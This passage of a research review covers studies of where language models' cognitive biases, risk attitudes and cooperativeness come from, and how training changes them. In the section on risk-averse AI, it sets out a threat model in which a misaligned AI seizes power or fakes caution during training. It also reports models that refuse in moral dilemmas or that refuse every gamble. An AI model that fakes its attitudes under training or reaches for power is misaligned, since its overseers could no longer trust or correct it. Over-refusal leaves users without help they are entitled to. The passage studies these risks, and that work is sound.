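Mistral's results suggest that a model can have a bias even if it scores low. When the researchers first showed the pretrained model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's 0.29 without examples. Mistral apparently acquired the bias in pretraining, and the examples helped it answer in a way that revealed it. The other pretrained models still scored low after seeing examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

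### Exchanging the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) followed this up in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists mainly of conversations with an assistant, while Flan contains single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. If biases come from the example answers in these datasets, OLMo and T5 should resemble each other after tuning on the same one. If biases come from pretraining, the two tuned versions of OLMo should resemble each other despite their different tuning data.

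Chance also affects the result, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and some of the initial weights. The researchers therefore tuned each of the four combinations with three different seeds. They tested the models for 32 biases, comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do.

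The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured the distances between models. Models that shared a pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models that did not. Models that shared instruction data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for those that did not. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that most biases come from pretraining and that tuning only modifies them. They found the same pattern in six versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned.

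Pretraining was clearly the better predictor, but not a strong one. Sharing a pretrained model brought two models only 11% closer together. A silhouette score of 1 means groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two starting models.

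To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This could have preserved more of the pretrained model's behavior than full tuning would. The results for Llama-2 and Mistral partly reduce this concern, because those models' developers tuned all the weights, but six models are too few to settle it.

The overall pattern also need not hold for every bias. Only a few of the 32 concern risk:

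- the certainty effect
- loss aversion
- the disposition effect, which is selling winning investments too early and holding on to losing ones
- risk compensation, which is taking more risks when protected

None of the tests measured ordinary risk aversion or cooperation in a game. The certainty effect and loss aversion show the clearest differences, and they point to different sources. These are the average scores over three seeds:

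| Pretrained model and tuning data | Certainty effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| T5, Flan | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The certainty effect depended more on the pretrained model. The T5 versions scored 0.13 higher than the OLMo versions on average, while changing the instruction data made almost no difference. But results varied so much between seeds that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Training OLMo on Tulu-2 with different seeds gave scores of −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, so an experiment with one seed could have found the effect or its opposite.

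Loss aversion depended more on the instruction data. Every model tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than every model tuned on Flan, whichever pretrained model it started from. But loss aversion is one of 32 biases, and among that many, some striking patterns will appear by chance. The Allen Institute's own fully tuned OLMo also scored −0.02, although its developers had used Tulu-2. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's loss aversion comes from pretraining just because most of its other biases do.

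Both datasets consist of example answers, so cross-tuning compares the effects of pretraining and SFT but leaves out preference optimisation. To test preference optimisation with the same design, researchers could take SFT models from two developers, use DPO to tune each model separately on each developer's preference data, and see whether the size of the models' bets depends more on the starting model or on the preference data.

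### Inaction in moral choices

Chat models tend to recommend doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and this tendency seems to come from post-training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared four chat models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved a choice between self-interest and the common good, and others involved whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome. People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. The chat models showed this bias more strongly than people did.

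The models were also more altruistic when altruism required no action. One dilemma involves a job you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Much of their apparent altruism may therefore have been a preference for inaction.

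The models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. Someone who prefers inaction would answer "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that favours "no" would answer "no" to both. The difference between opposite wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people, but between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

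To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, while the pretrained version and Centaur had neither. The pretrained model might lack the biases only because it answers inconsistently, but this is less likely to explain Centaur's result, because Centaur was fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments of this kind. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't produce the biases, and something in the chat model's training probably does.

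Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that aligning the model for chatbot use "induced the biases". He argued that asking people to rate answers isn't enough to detect such problems, because a rater who sees one answer at a time may not notice that different wording would have reversed it. Preference optimisation could plausibly miss the biases this way. But the experiment compared a pretrained model with a finished chat model, so the biases could instead have come from the example answers used in SFT.

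Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *OMIT the Action* and found big differences between chat models. In one of its 218 scenarios, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and in the second, the friend goes ahead unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" in both versions leaves the deer alive in the first and lets it die in the second, so its answers reflect a preference for inaction rather than a view about the deer.

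The rate of such double refusals ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Larger models within a family had lower rates. Llama-3.1-8B refused both times in 49% of scenarios, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-70B. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios that simulated philosophers disagreed about, which raised the average rate to about 30%, from 17% in a random selection. Inaction always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a dislike of acting from a habit of saying "no". The researchers did not test any base models.

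A preference for inaction could easily be mistaken for financial caution, because doing nothing in most investment tasks means not investing. In the Gneezy-Potters task, for example, a model that does nothing keeps its $10. Researchers could test for this by telling the model that it has already staked the full $10 and asking how much to withdraw. A risk-averse model would withdraw most of the money, while a model that merely prefers inaction would leave it staked.

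### Reading a choice layer by layer

A few researchers have looked for the effects of tuning inside the network. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. Versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma showed the effect, particularly after fine-tuning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took a similar approach to the choice to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

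This model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each of its 32 layers adds to those numbers. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the list into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that calculation after an earlier layer, which gives a provisional answer. Each reading below is the probability of "Cooperate" divided by the combined probability of the two action words.

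Lekeas and Stamatopoulos included in their prompts an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected. Averaged over 50 prompts, the readings pointed to defection for roughly the first three quarters of the network. They then shifted towards cooperation, which reached 95% at layer 30 before falling to 39% at layer 31, the final layer. The researchers describe this as a cooperative override that the final layer corrects.

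The calculation behind the provisional answers is designed for the output of the last layer, so a reading of 95% at layer 30 doesn't mean that the model first chose to cooperate and then switched. The prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and the model's most likely continuation began "Please respond with your answer". The final figure of 39% therefore compares two words, neither of which was the most likely next word.

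The readings also predict the model's play poorly. Removing the game's name from the prompt made Llama-3-8B far more cooperative, but the final reading stayed between 36% and 39%. Among the three models Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare, Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading, 82%, yet it defected in nearly every round after reasoning. They argue that the final readings match how cooperatively the models play after reasoning, but their argument treats Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative, which their own results contradict.

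### Changing the choice from inside

The researchers also intervened in the network to see whether they could control the choice. They compared the model's internal state at layer 22 on contrasting prompts and used the average difference to define a direction, v. They then set the state's component along v to a chosen value, c. If h is the original state and v has length 1, the new state is

h_new = h + (c − v·h) × v.

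They changed only the last position in the prompt and left every other direction unchanged. As c rose from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0% to 93%, and the model's text remained fluent. Simply adding multiples of v at three layers also worked, but large additions turned the text into repetitive nonsense. Random directions had only erratic effects.

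This is good evidence that v can control the choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect" in these prompts. It is less clear that v represents a willingness to cooperate. When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got directions almost at right angles to v. Setting the component along these new directions had much less effect and never raised the probability of cooperating above 51%.

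The stag hunt casts further doubt on that interpretation. In the researchers' version, two players who both hunt the stag earn 4 points each, a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare always earns 3. Adding more of v made the model more likely to choose the hare. So v made the model more cooperative in one game but more cautious about its partner in another. A developer who used v to make an assistant more cooperative might also make it more likely to turn down joint investments.

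These interventions show how one chat model's choices can be changed. The researchers did not repeat them on the base model, so the results don't establish which stage of training produced v.

### When the actions are called Circle and Square

The override depends heavily on the names of the actions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos presented the prisoner's dilemma as an unnamed task, first with the usual action names and then with "Circle" and "Square", while keeping the payoffs the same. These are the average cooperation rates when copies of a model played each other:

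| Model | "Cooperate" and "Defect" | "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 47% |

All four models cooperated less with neutral labels, although the incentives had not changed. Inside Llama-3-8B, the late swing towards cooperation disappeared and the final reading fell to 15%. The model was probably copying the invented history rather than responding to the higher payoff from defecting, because in other games with neutral labels it gave a probability of 85 to 93% to whichever action filled that history.

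The three larger models also cooperated much less, between 0% and 39% of the time, in six new social dilemmas that the researchers generated at random with neutral labels. They therefore cooperated every time in the familiar game more because of the word "Cooperate" than because of the payoffs. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models were similarly sensitive to option labels in moral questions, and therefore rejected earlier conclusions about models' moral views.

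Labels do not explain all the differences between models, since the models in Affonso's survey differed widely even when the options were labelled with neutral letters. But a developer who wants to know whether an assistant will cooperate in a joint venture should not rely on a test that calls one option "Cooperate", because real contracts and investments seldom label the cooperative choice so clearly.

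### The same reading in the base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama's override was stronger in the base version of Llama-3-8B than in the instruction-tuned one. In the base model, the reading passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% at layers 27 and 28, and was still strongly cooperative at the output. They conclude that the leaning towards cooperation came from pretraining and that instruction tuning restrained it. They suggest that the base model picked it up from human writing, which tends to be cooperative in tone, but they did not test this.

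The result is evidence that preference tuning need not be what draws a model to the word "Cooperate". It also fits the average drop in cooperation after SFT in CoopShift. But it comes from one pair of models in one game, and several features of the experiment could have exaggerated the contrast between the two models.

The prompts contained none of the special markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. Plain text is the usual input for a base model but not for a chat model, so the missing markers may have affected the two differently. When the researchers made the same comparison with an earlier set of prompts, the chat model's reading peaked at about 80% rather than 95%, so changing the prompts alone can shift the readings considerably.

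"Cooperate" also came first in the list of actions, and some base models seem to favour the first option. In the researchers' tests with neutral labels, the pattern across layers depended on which label came first. The base model did not simply copy the history, which contained only defection, but it may have favoured "cooperate" because of its position as well as the word itself. Reversing the order of the actions would separate the effect of position from that of the word.

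Actual play supports half of the claim. With the normal chat format, Llama-3-8B-Instruct nearly always defected when the prompt named the game, so the tuned model does avoid cooperating in that setting. However, the researchers did not have the base model play the same games, and the chat model's readings predicted its own choices poorly. The result also may not extend to larger models. Without a reading from the base version of Llama-3-70B, we can't tell whether post-training reduced that model's cooperation, increased it or left it much the same.

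Even if the contrast in the 8B model is real, it covers all of Meta's post-training, so we can't tell from it which stage is responsible. Tülu 3 would be a good model for the next test because its base, SFT and DPO versions are public. Researchers could give all three the same prompts, with the actions in both orders, and see whether the final correction appears after SFT or only after DPO.

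## Training a model on purpose to be cautious or cooperative

Some researchers pick an attitude to risk, or to other players, and train a model to have it. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained Llama to have two chosen levels of risk aversion. Such experiments show which attitudes training can produce, but ordinary chat training may produce different ones.

### The case for risk-averse AI

Ouyang and colleagues present the caution that followed their harmlessness tuning as a drawback, but some researchers want more of it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that developers should try to make AI systems risk-averse as a safeguard. A future system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and might have a chance to seize power. If it is risk-neutral about resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of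 succeeding, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe, whereas a risk-averse system would accept far less.

The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and uses this utility function as an example:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of unlimited wealth is worth at most 0.5. Suppose a system with no money believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers the promise when

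0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true of any payment above about $393. As a permanent wage, discounted at 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

With CARA, a player's choices between gambles do not depend on how much money they already have. This avoids having to decide how much wealth to count for a model with no savings. A player with the utility function above would stake about $6 in the Gneezy-Potters task, whether they had $10 or $10,000.

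Stronger risk aversion is not always safer. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $393. A system that was nearly certain it could seize power would still try, however risk-averse it was.

The main objection is that developers can train a system only on small gambles, and its caution may not extend to a real opportunity to take over. An ambitious system might also fake caution during training. Forethought replies that developers can partly test whether caution extends to larger stakes by training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It adds that a general preference for modest, likely payments would give some protection even if the system didn't follow the formula exactly, and that developers could benefit from deals with systems not yet powerful enough to take over. These are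 good reasons to try the idea, but Forethought concedes that a huge gap remains between any such test and a real chance at power.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it with astronomically large prizes. The original model chose the cautious option about 2% of the time, compared with around 70% after SFT and 52% after DPO. Preference optimisation can therefore make a model more cautious at stakes far beyond those used in training, although the DPO model still took the risky option almost half the time.

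In a separate experiment, they trained a reward model that scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the intended attitude seems much easier for a model than acting on it.

### A written character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to produce the same attitude without training on such menus of gambles. They wrote 12 constitutions, each a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements describing a character with the CARA utility function above. One statement reads, "I am risk-averse, not timid". Thornley co-authored both experiments, so neither is an independent test of his proposal.

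The constitutions differed in three ways. Some included two or four worked examples of gambles, and others had none. Some listed values of the utility function. Half used declarative statements such as "I am risk-averse", and half gave procedures for particular situations, such as decisions involving money.

The researchers used two sizes of Qwen and two of Gemma, all already chat models. They made two copies of each. The teacher had the constitution in its prompt, and the student did not. The student answered questions from a set of 960 open-ended prompts, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise. For each token the student wrote, the researchers calculated

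ln p_student(token) − ln p_teacher(token).

Training made a token less likely when the student assigned it a higher log-probability than the teacher did, and more likely when the student assigned it a lower one. On average, the difference in log-probability is the KL divergence between student and teacher, so a perfectly trained student would answer as if the constitution were in its prompt.

No person or reward model compares answers in this method, so it is not preference optimisation, but it has nearly the same mathematics. For whole answers, minimising the divergence from the teacher is equivalent to maximising the reward

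r(y) = ln[p_teacher(y) / p_old(y)]

with a KL penalty of strength b = 1. An answer earns a high reward if adding the constitution to the prompt makes it much more likely.

Dhoot and colleagues compared the students with models trained by three of the methods from the earlier experiment. The SFT version learned from 1,000 gambles with worked solutions. Tie-training replaced 300 of these with gambles in which two or more options were equally good. The DPO version learned from 600 pairs of answers, each with a preferred CARA solution and a rejected risk-neutral one.

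### Choices between gambles

In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the second a 78% chance of winning $890,000. Otherwise, the model loses its $70,000. The second gamble is worth about $665,000 more on average, but the target player prefers the first because the chance of a loss is 14% instead of 22%. The benchmark calls this choice "Cooperate", although there is no other player. These are the percentages of target choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes:

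| Model | Original | SFT | Tie-training | DPO | Constitutions (average of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 69* | 52 | 47 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 19 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 47 | 89 | 13 | 69 |

The asterisk marks a result based on fewer readable answers, since under 95% of that model's responses named an identifiable option.

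No method was best for every model. DPO barely changed either Gemma model but had the largest effect on Qwen3.8-27B, where SFT had no effect. By contrast, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found DPO consistently better than SFT at producing a chosen attitude to risk. Each baseline in the table comes from a single training run, so another run might rank the methods differently.

A model could answer the $70,000 question correctly just by avoiding the option more likely to lose money, so the researchers also included a separate set of questions that an overly cautious player would get wrong. SFT raised Gemma-4-31B's score on these questions from 82% to 97%, and tie-training raised it to 99%, while the constitutions lowered it to 70% on average. For this model, tie-training worked better both for avoiding long shots and for accepting good bets.

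### What the models say about themselves

The constitutions had a much clearer advantage when the researchers asked about the models' attitudes directly. The models read 1,000 statements, such as one expressing a preference for government bonds over stocks, and answered whether they would say the same. These are the percentages of answers that fit a risk-averse character:

| Model | Original | SFT | Tie-training | DPO | Constitutions (average of 12) |
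|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73 | 72 | 71 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 81 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 51 | 67 | 56 | 51 | 97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51 | 60 | 53 | 52 | 97 |

Tie-training raised the share of target choices Gemma-4-31B made from 14% to 89% but hardly changed how it described itself on the questionnaire, so a developer who relied on those answers would have missed almost the entire effect.

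Dhoot and colleagues suggest that the baselines changed stated attitudes much less because a rule for one situation does not give the model evidence about what kind of character it is, as "I am risk-averse" does. They did not test this directly, but their results for Qwen3.8-27B offer some support. With declarative constitutions, 95% of its answers fitted a risk-averse character on average, compared with 66% for procedural ones. Using declarative instead of procedural wording raised its target choices by only 4 percentage points.

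A simpler explanation is that the declarative constitutions resemble the questionnaire, since both contain first-person statements about risk. The baselines learned from calculations about gambles instead. SFT even made Gemma-4-12B more likely to agree with risk-neutral statements (its score on them rose from 53% to 74%), perhaps because it had learned to describe itself as a careful calculator.

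The original models' scores near 50% may not reflect a balanced attitude either. A model that answered "no" to every statement would score 50%, so these models may not have been claiming any attitude. The constitutions could have raised the score partly by making the models more likely to describe themselves.

The amount of training differed too. Each student trained on 64,000 of its own answers. SFT made four passes through 1,000 examples, and DPO made three passes through 600 pairs. Both Gemma students made most of their gains after the first 2 million tokens, so a comparison with equal amounts of training could give quite different results.

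Further questions covered power-seeking, survival and other traits, but many of the baseline results are unusable because the SFT and tie-trained Gemma models often began a long calculation and reached the 64-token limit before naming an option. Tie-trained Gemma-4-12B, for example, scored 100% on one question set, but that score is based only on the few answers the researchers could read. The statements about risk did not have this problem.

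The constitutions also made models more willing to take a smaller reward now instead of a larger one later. This preference rose from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B. A control constitution about an unrelated character raised it to 53%, so about half the increase may have come from character training in general. Training a model to accept a smaller reward that is certain may also teach it to accept a smaller reward that comes sooner.

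### Transfer to new situations

Dhoot and colleagues changed the question format in four ways to test whether the models had learned an attitude or just the format. They placed the decision inside a larger task, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words, or asked how much of a budget to put into a gamble. For each model, they tested the student that had done best on the original menus.

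| Model | Original | Best baseline | Constitution student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 57% (tie-training) | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28% | 50% (tie-training) | 95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47% | 85% (SFT) | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 83% (tie-training) | 75% |

Choosing the best of 12 students favours the constitutions, but selection cannot easily explain a gap of 45 percentage points.

The Qwen results are puzzling because the same Qwen3.8-27B student made the target choice only 39% of the time on the original menus. This may be due to the menu prompt's instructions to think briefly and not explain calculations, which conflict with the constitution's requirement to write out the utility calculation in full. The new formats had no such instructions, and the student typically wrote about 2,500 tokens in the budget task.

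Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem. Its student answered the 64 budget questions without calculating and was too cautious on every one. It also refused every gamble in another 64 questions where gambling was the better choice. The same model answered all 64 correctly when the constitution was in its prompt, so training had replaced a precise attitude to risk with a general habit of refusing gambles.

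This model's caution mostly did not extend to users' money, which fits the constitution's rule that caution should apply to the model's own resources and not override a user's preferences. When the money belonged to a user, the Gemma-4-31B students made the cautious choice 25% of the time on average, close to the original model's 21%. The tie-trained version did so 81% of the time. The students' low transfer of caution to users' money could be a benefit in an investment assistant.

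### Matching a person's attitude to risk

An assistant that invests for different people may need different levels of caution. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) introduced a Risk Disparity Score, which measures how well a model's responses fit an assigned persona's attitude to risk. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested whether DPO or examples in the prompt could improve the fit, and found that DPO helped with choices about losses.

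An earlier version of the paper, by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), describes the training in detail. The researchers gave 400 invented personas to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. When asked directly, both models gave answers about risk-taking that depended strongly on the persona. Llama classed 44% of the men but only 4% of the women as risk-loving, and on average it invested $6.33 of $10 in stocks for men and $5.11 for women.

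These differences almost disappeared when the models chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. The researchers summarised the choices with a formula in which a gain of x dollars is worth x^α to the persona and a loss of x dollars is worth −λx^β. An α above 1 means that each extra dollar of gain is worth more than the last, which favours gambling. Llama's average α was 1.22 for both male and female personas.

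The researchers used the model's own labels for the DPO training. If the model had classed a persona as risk-loving, the preferred answer was a statement such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the rejected answer was more cautious or neutral. No person judged the pairs, and none of them contained a gamble with amounts and probabilities.

In tests on new personas, DPO raised Llama's λ from 0.32 to 0.55 for those meant to be cautious about both gains and losses, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.16 for those meant to be bold about both. Before training, the cautious personas had the lower λ, so DPO corrected the order. But α changed by less than 0.01 in every group. Even after DPO, the fitted values imply that the cautious personas weigh a $100 loss only about a third as heavily as a $100 gain. OLMo's values also moved in the intended directions, but by less.

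The labels came from what Llama and OLMo already associated with each persona, so DPO seems to have made the models apply that stereotype to a new task. A comparison before and after DPO would show personas becoming more cautious at the preference stage, although the stereotype about which personas should be cautious came from earlier training.

### A self-interested and a Kantian GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to control how a model treats other players. They trained two versions of GPT-4o with SFT on reasoning and choices derived from economic theory. The first followed *homo economicus*, a player who maximises their own payoff. The second followed *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

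The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed the standard form of the second type:

utility = (1 − κ) × payoff(my action, your action) + κ × payoff(my action, my action).

κ is the weight on the Kantian question. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates, this formula gives 3 for cooperating and 5(1 − κ) + κ for defecting, so cooperation is better when κ is above one half. If the partner defects, cooperation is better when κ is above one third. A player with κ above one half can therefore cooperate without trusting the partner or caring about the partner's payoff.

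Lu and colleagues tested the models on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game, and an ultimatum game with a choice between an equal and an unequal split. The original GPT-4o cooperated often and responded little to the payoffs. The fine-tuned versions followed their intended preferences more consistently, as expected, since their training examples came from games of this kind.

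In a harder test, each model set prices for one of two competing firms, with a prompt that implicitly encouraged either collusion or competition. With the collusion prompt, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price. The self-interested version charged less, and the Kantian version charged the least, though still more than the competitive equilibrium price. With the competition prompt, the self-interested version charged the equilibrium price, while the Kantian version charged well below it.

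The Kantian version's low prices do not follow from the formula above. If both firms charge the same price, their profits are highest at the monopoly price, so a player who considers only the firms' payoffs should charge more as κ rises. The model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes customers, instead of the utility function itself. Cooperation between players can harm outsiders, as GPT-4o's near-monopoly prices would harm customers.

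Training on a small set of economic examples also changed the model's moral judgements well outside economics. The researchers asked both trained versions about self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers when this saves more lives. Both approved of such cars, but the self-interested version was less willing to buy one if family members would be on board. The Kantian version's answer did not depend on who the passengers were.

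### From what training can do to what it did

Being able to change a model's tendency through training doesn't show that training caused it in the first place. With Dhoot and colleagues' method, a risk-averse constitution raised Gemma-4-12B's target choices from 10% to 77% on average, and a risk-seeking one lowered them to 4%. But all the models in these experiments were already chat models, so the results don't show where their original attitudes came from, including Gemma's initial 10%.

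Before any further training, all four models made the target choice between 83% and 89% of the time when given a risk-averse constitution in the prompt. Character training made them more likely to do without the prompt what they could already do with it. Ordinary chat training might similarly make cautious characters learned in pretraining more likely to appear, in which case both stages would have contributed to the models' caution.

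The DPO results give mixed evidence on whether ordinary preference data could make a model cautious by accident. Training on 600 pairs written to teach risk aversion changed the two Gemma models' choices by less than 2 percentage points, so a few prudent answers among general conversations might have very little effect. But developers often use far more comparisons, and DPO had a large effect on Qwen3-8B in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

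The control with an unrelated character is the closest condition here to ordinary chat training. The character is a meticulous, honest and welcoming person who looks after a town's mineral collection, and its constitution did not mention risk. Training on this constitution raised Gemma-4-12B's cautious choices from 10% to 22% and Gemma-4-31B's from 14% to 19%. The share of their self-descriptions that fitted a risk-averse character rose by 14 and 16 percentage points, respectively. The Qwen models' choices hardly changed, and the smaller Qwen model described itself as less risk-averse. Training a model to be honest and welcoming can therefore make it somewhat more cautious as a side effect, but the effect depends on the model and is much smaller than that of the risk-averse constitutions in Gemma.
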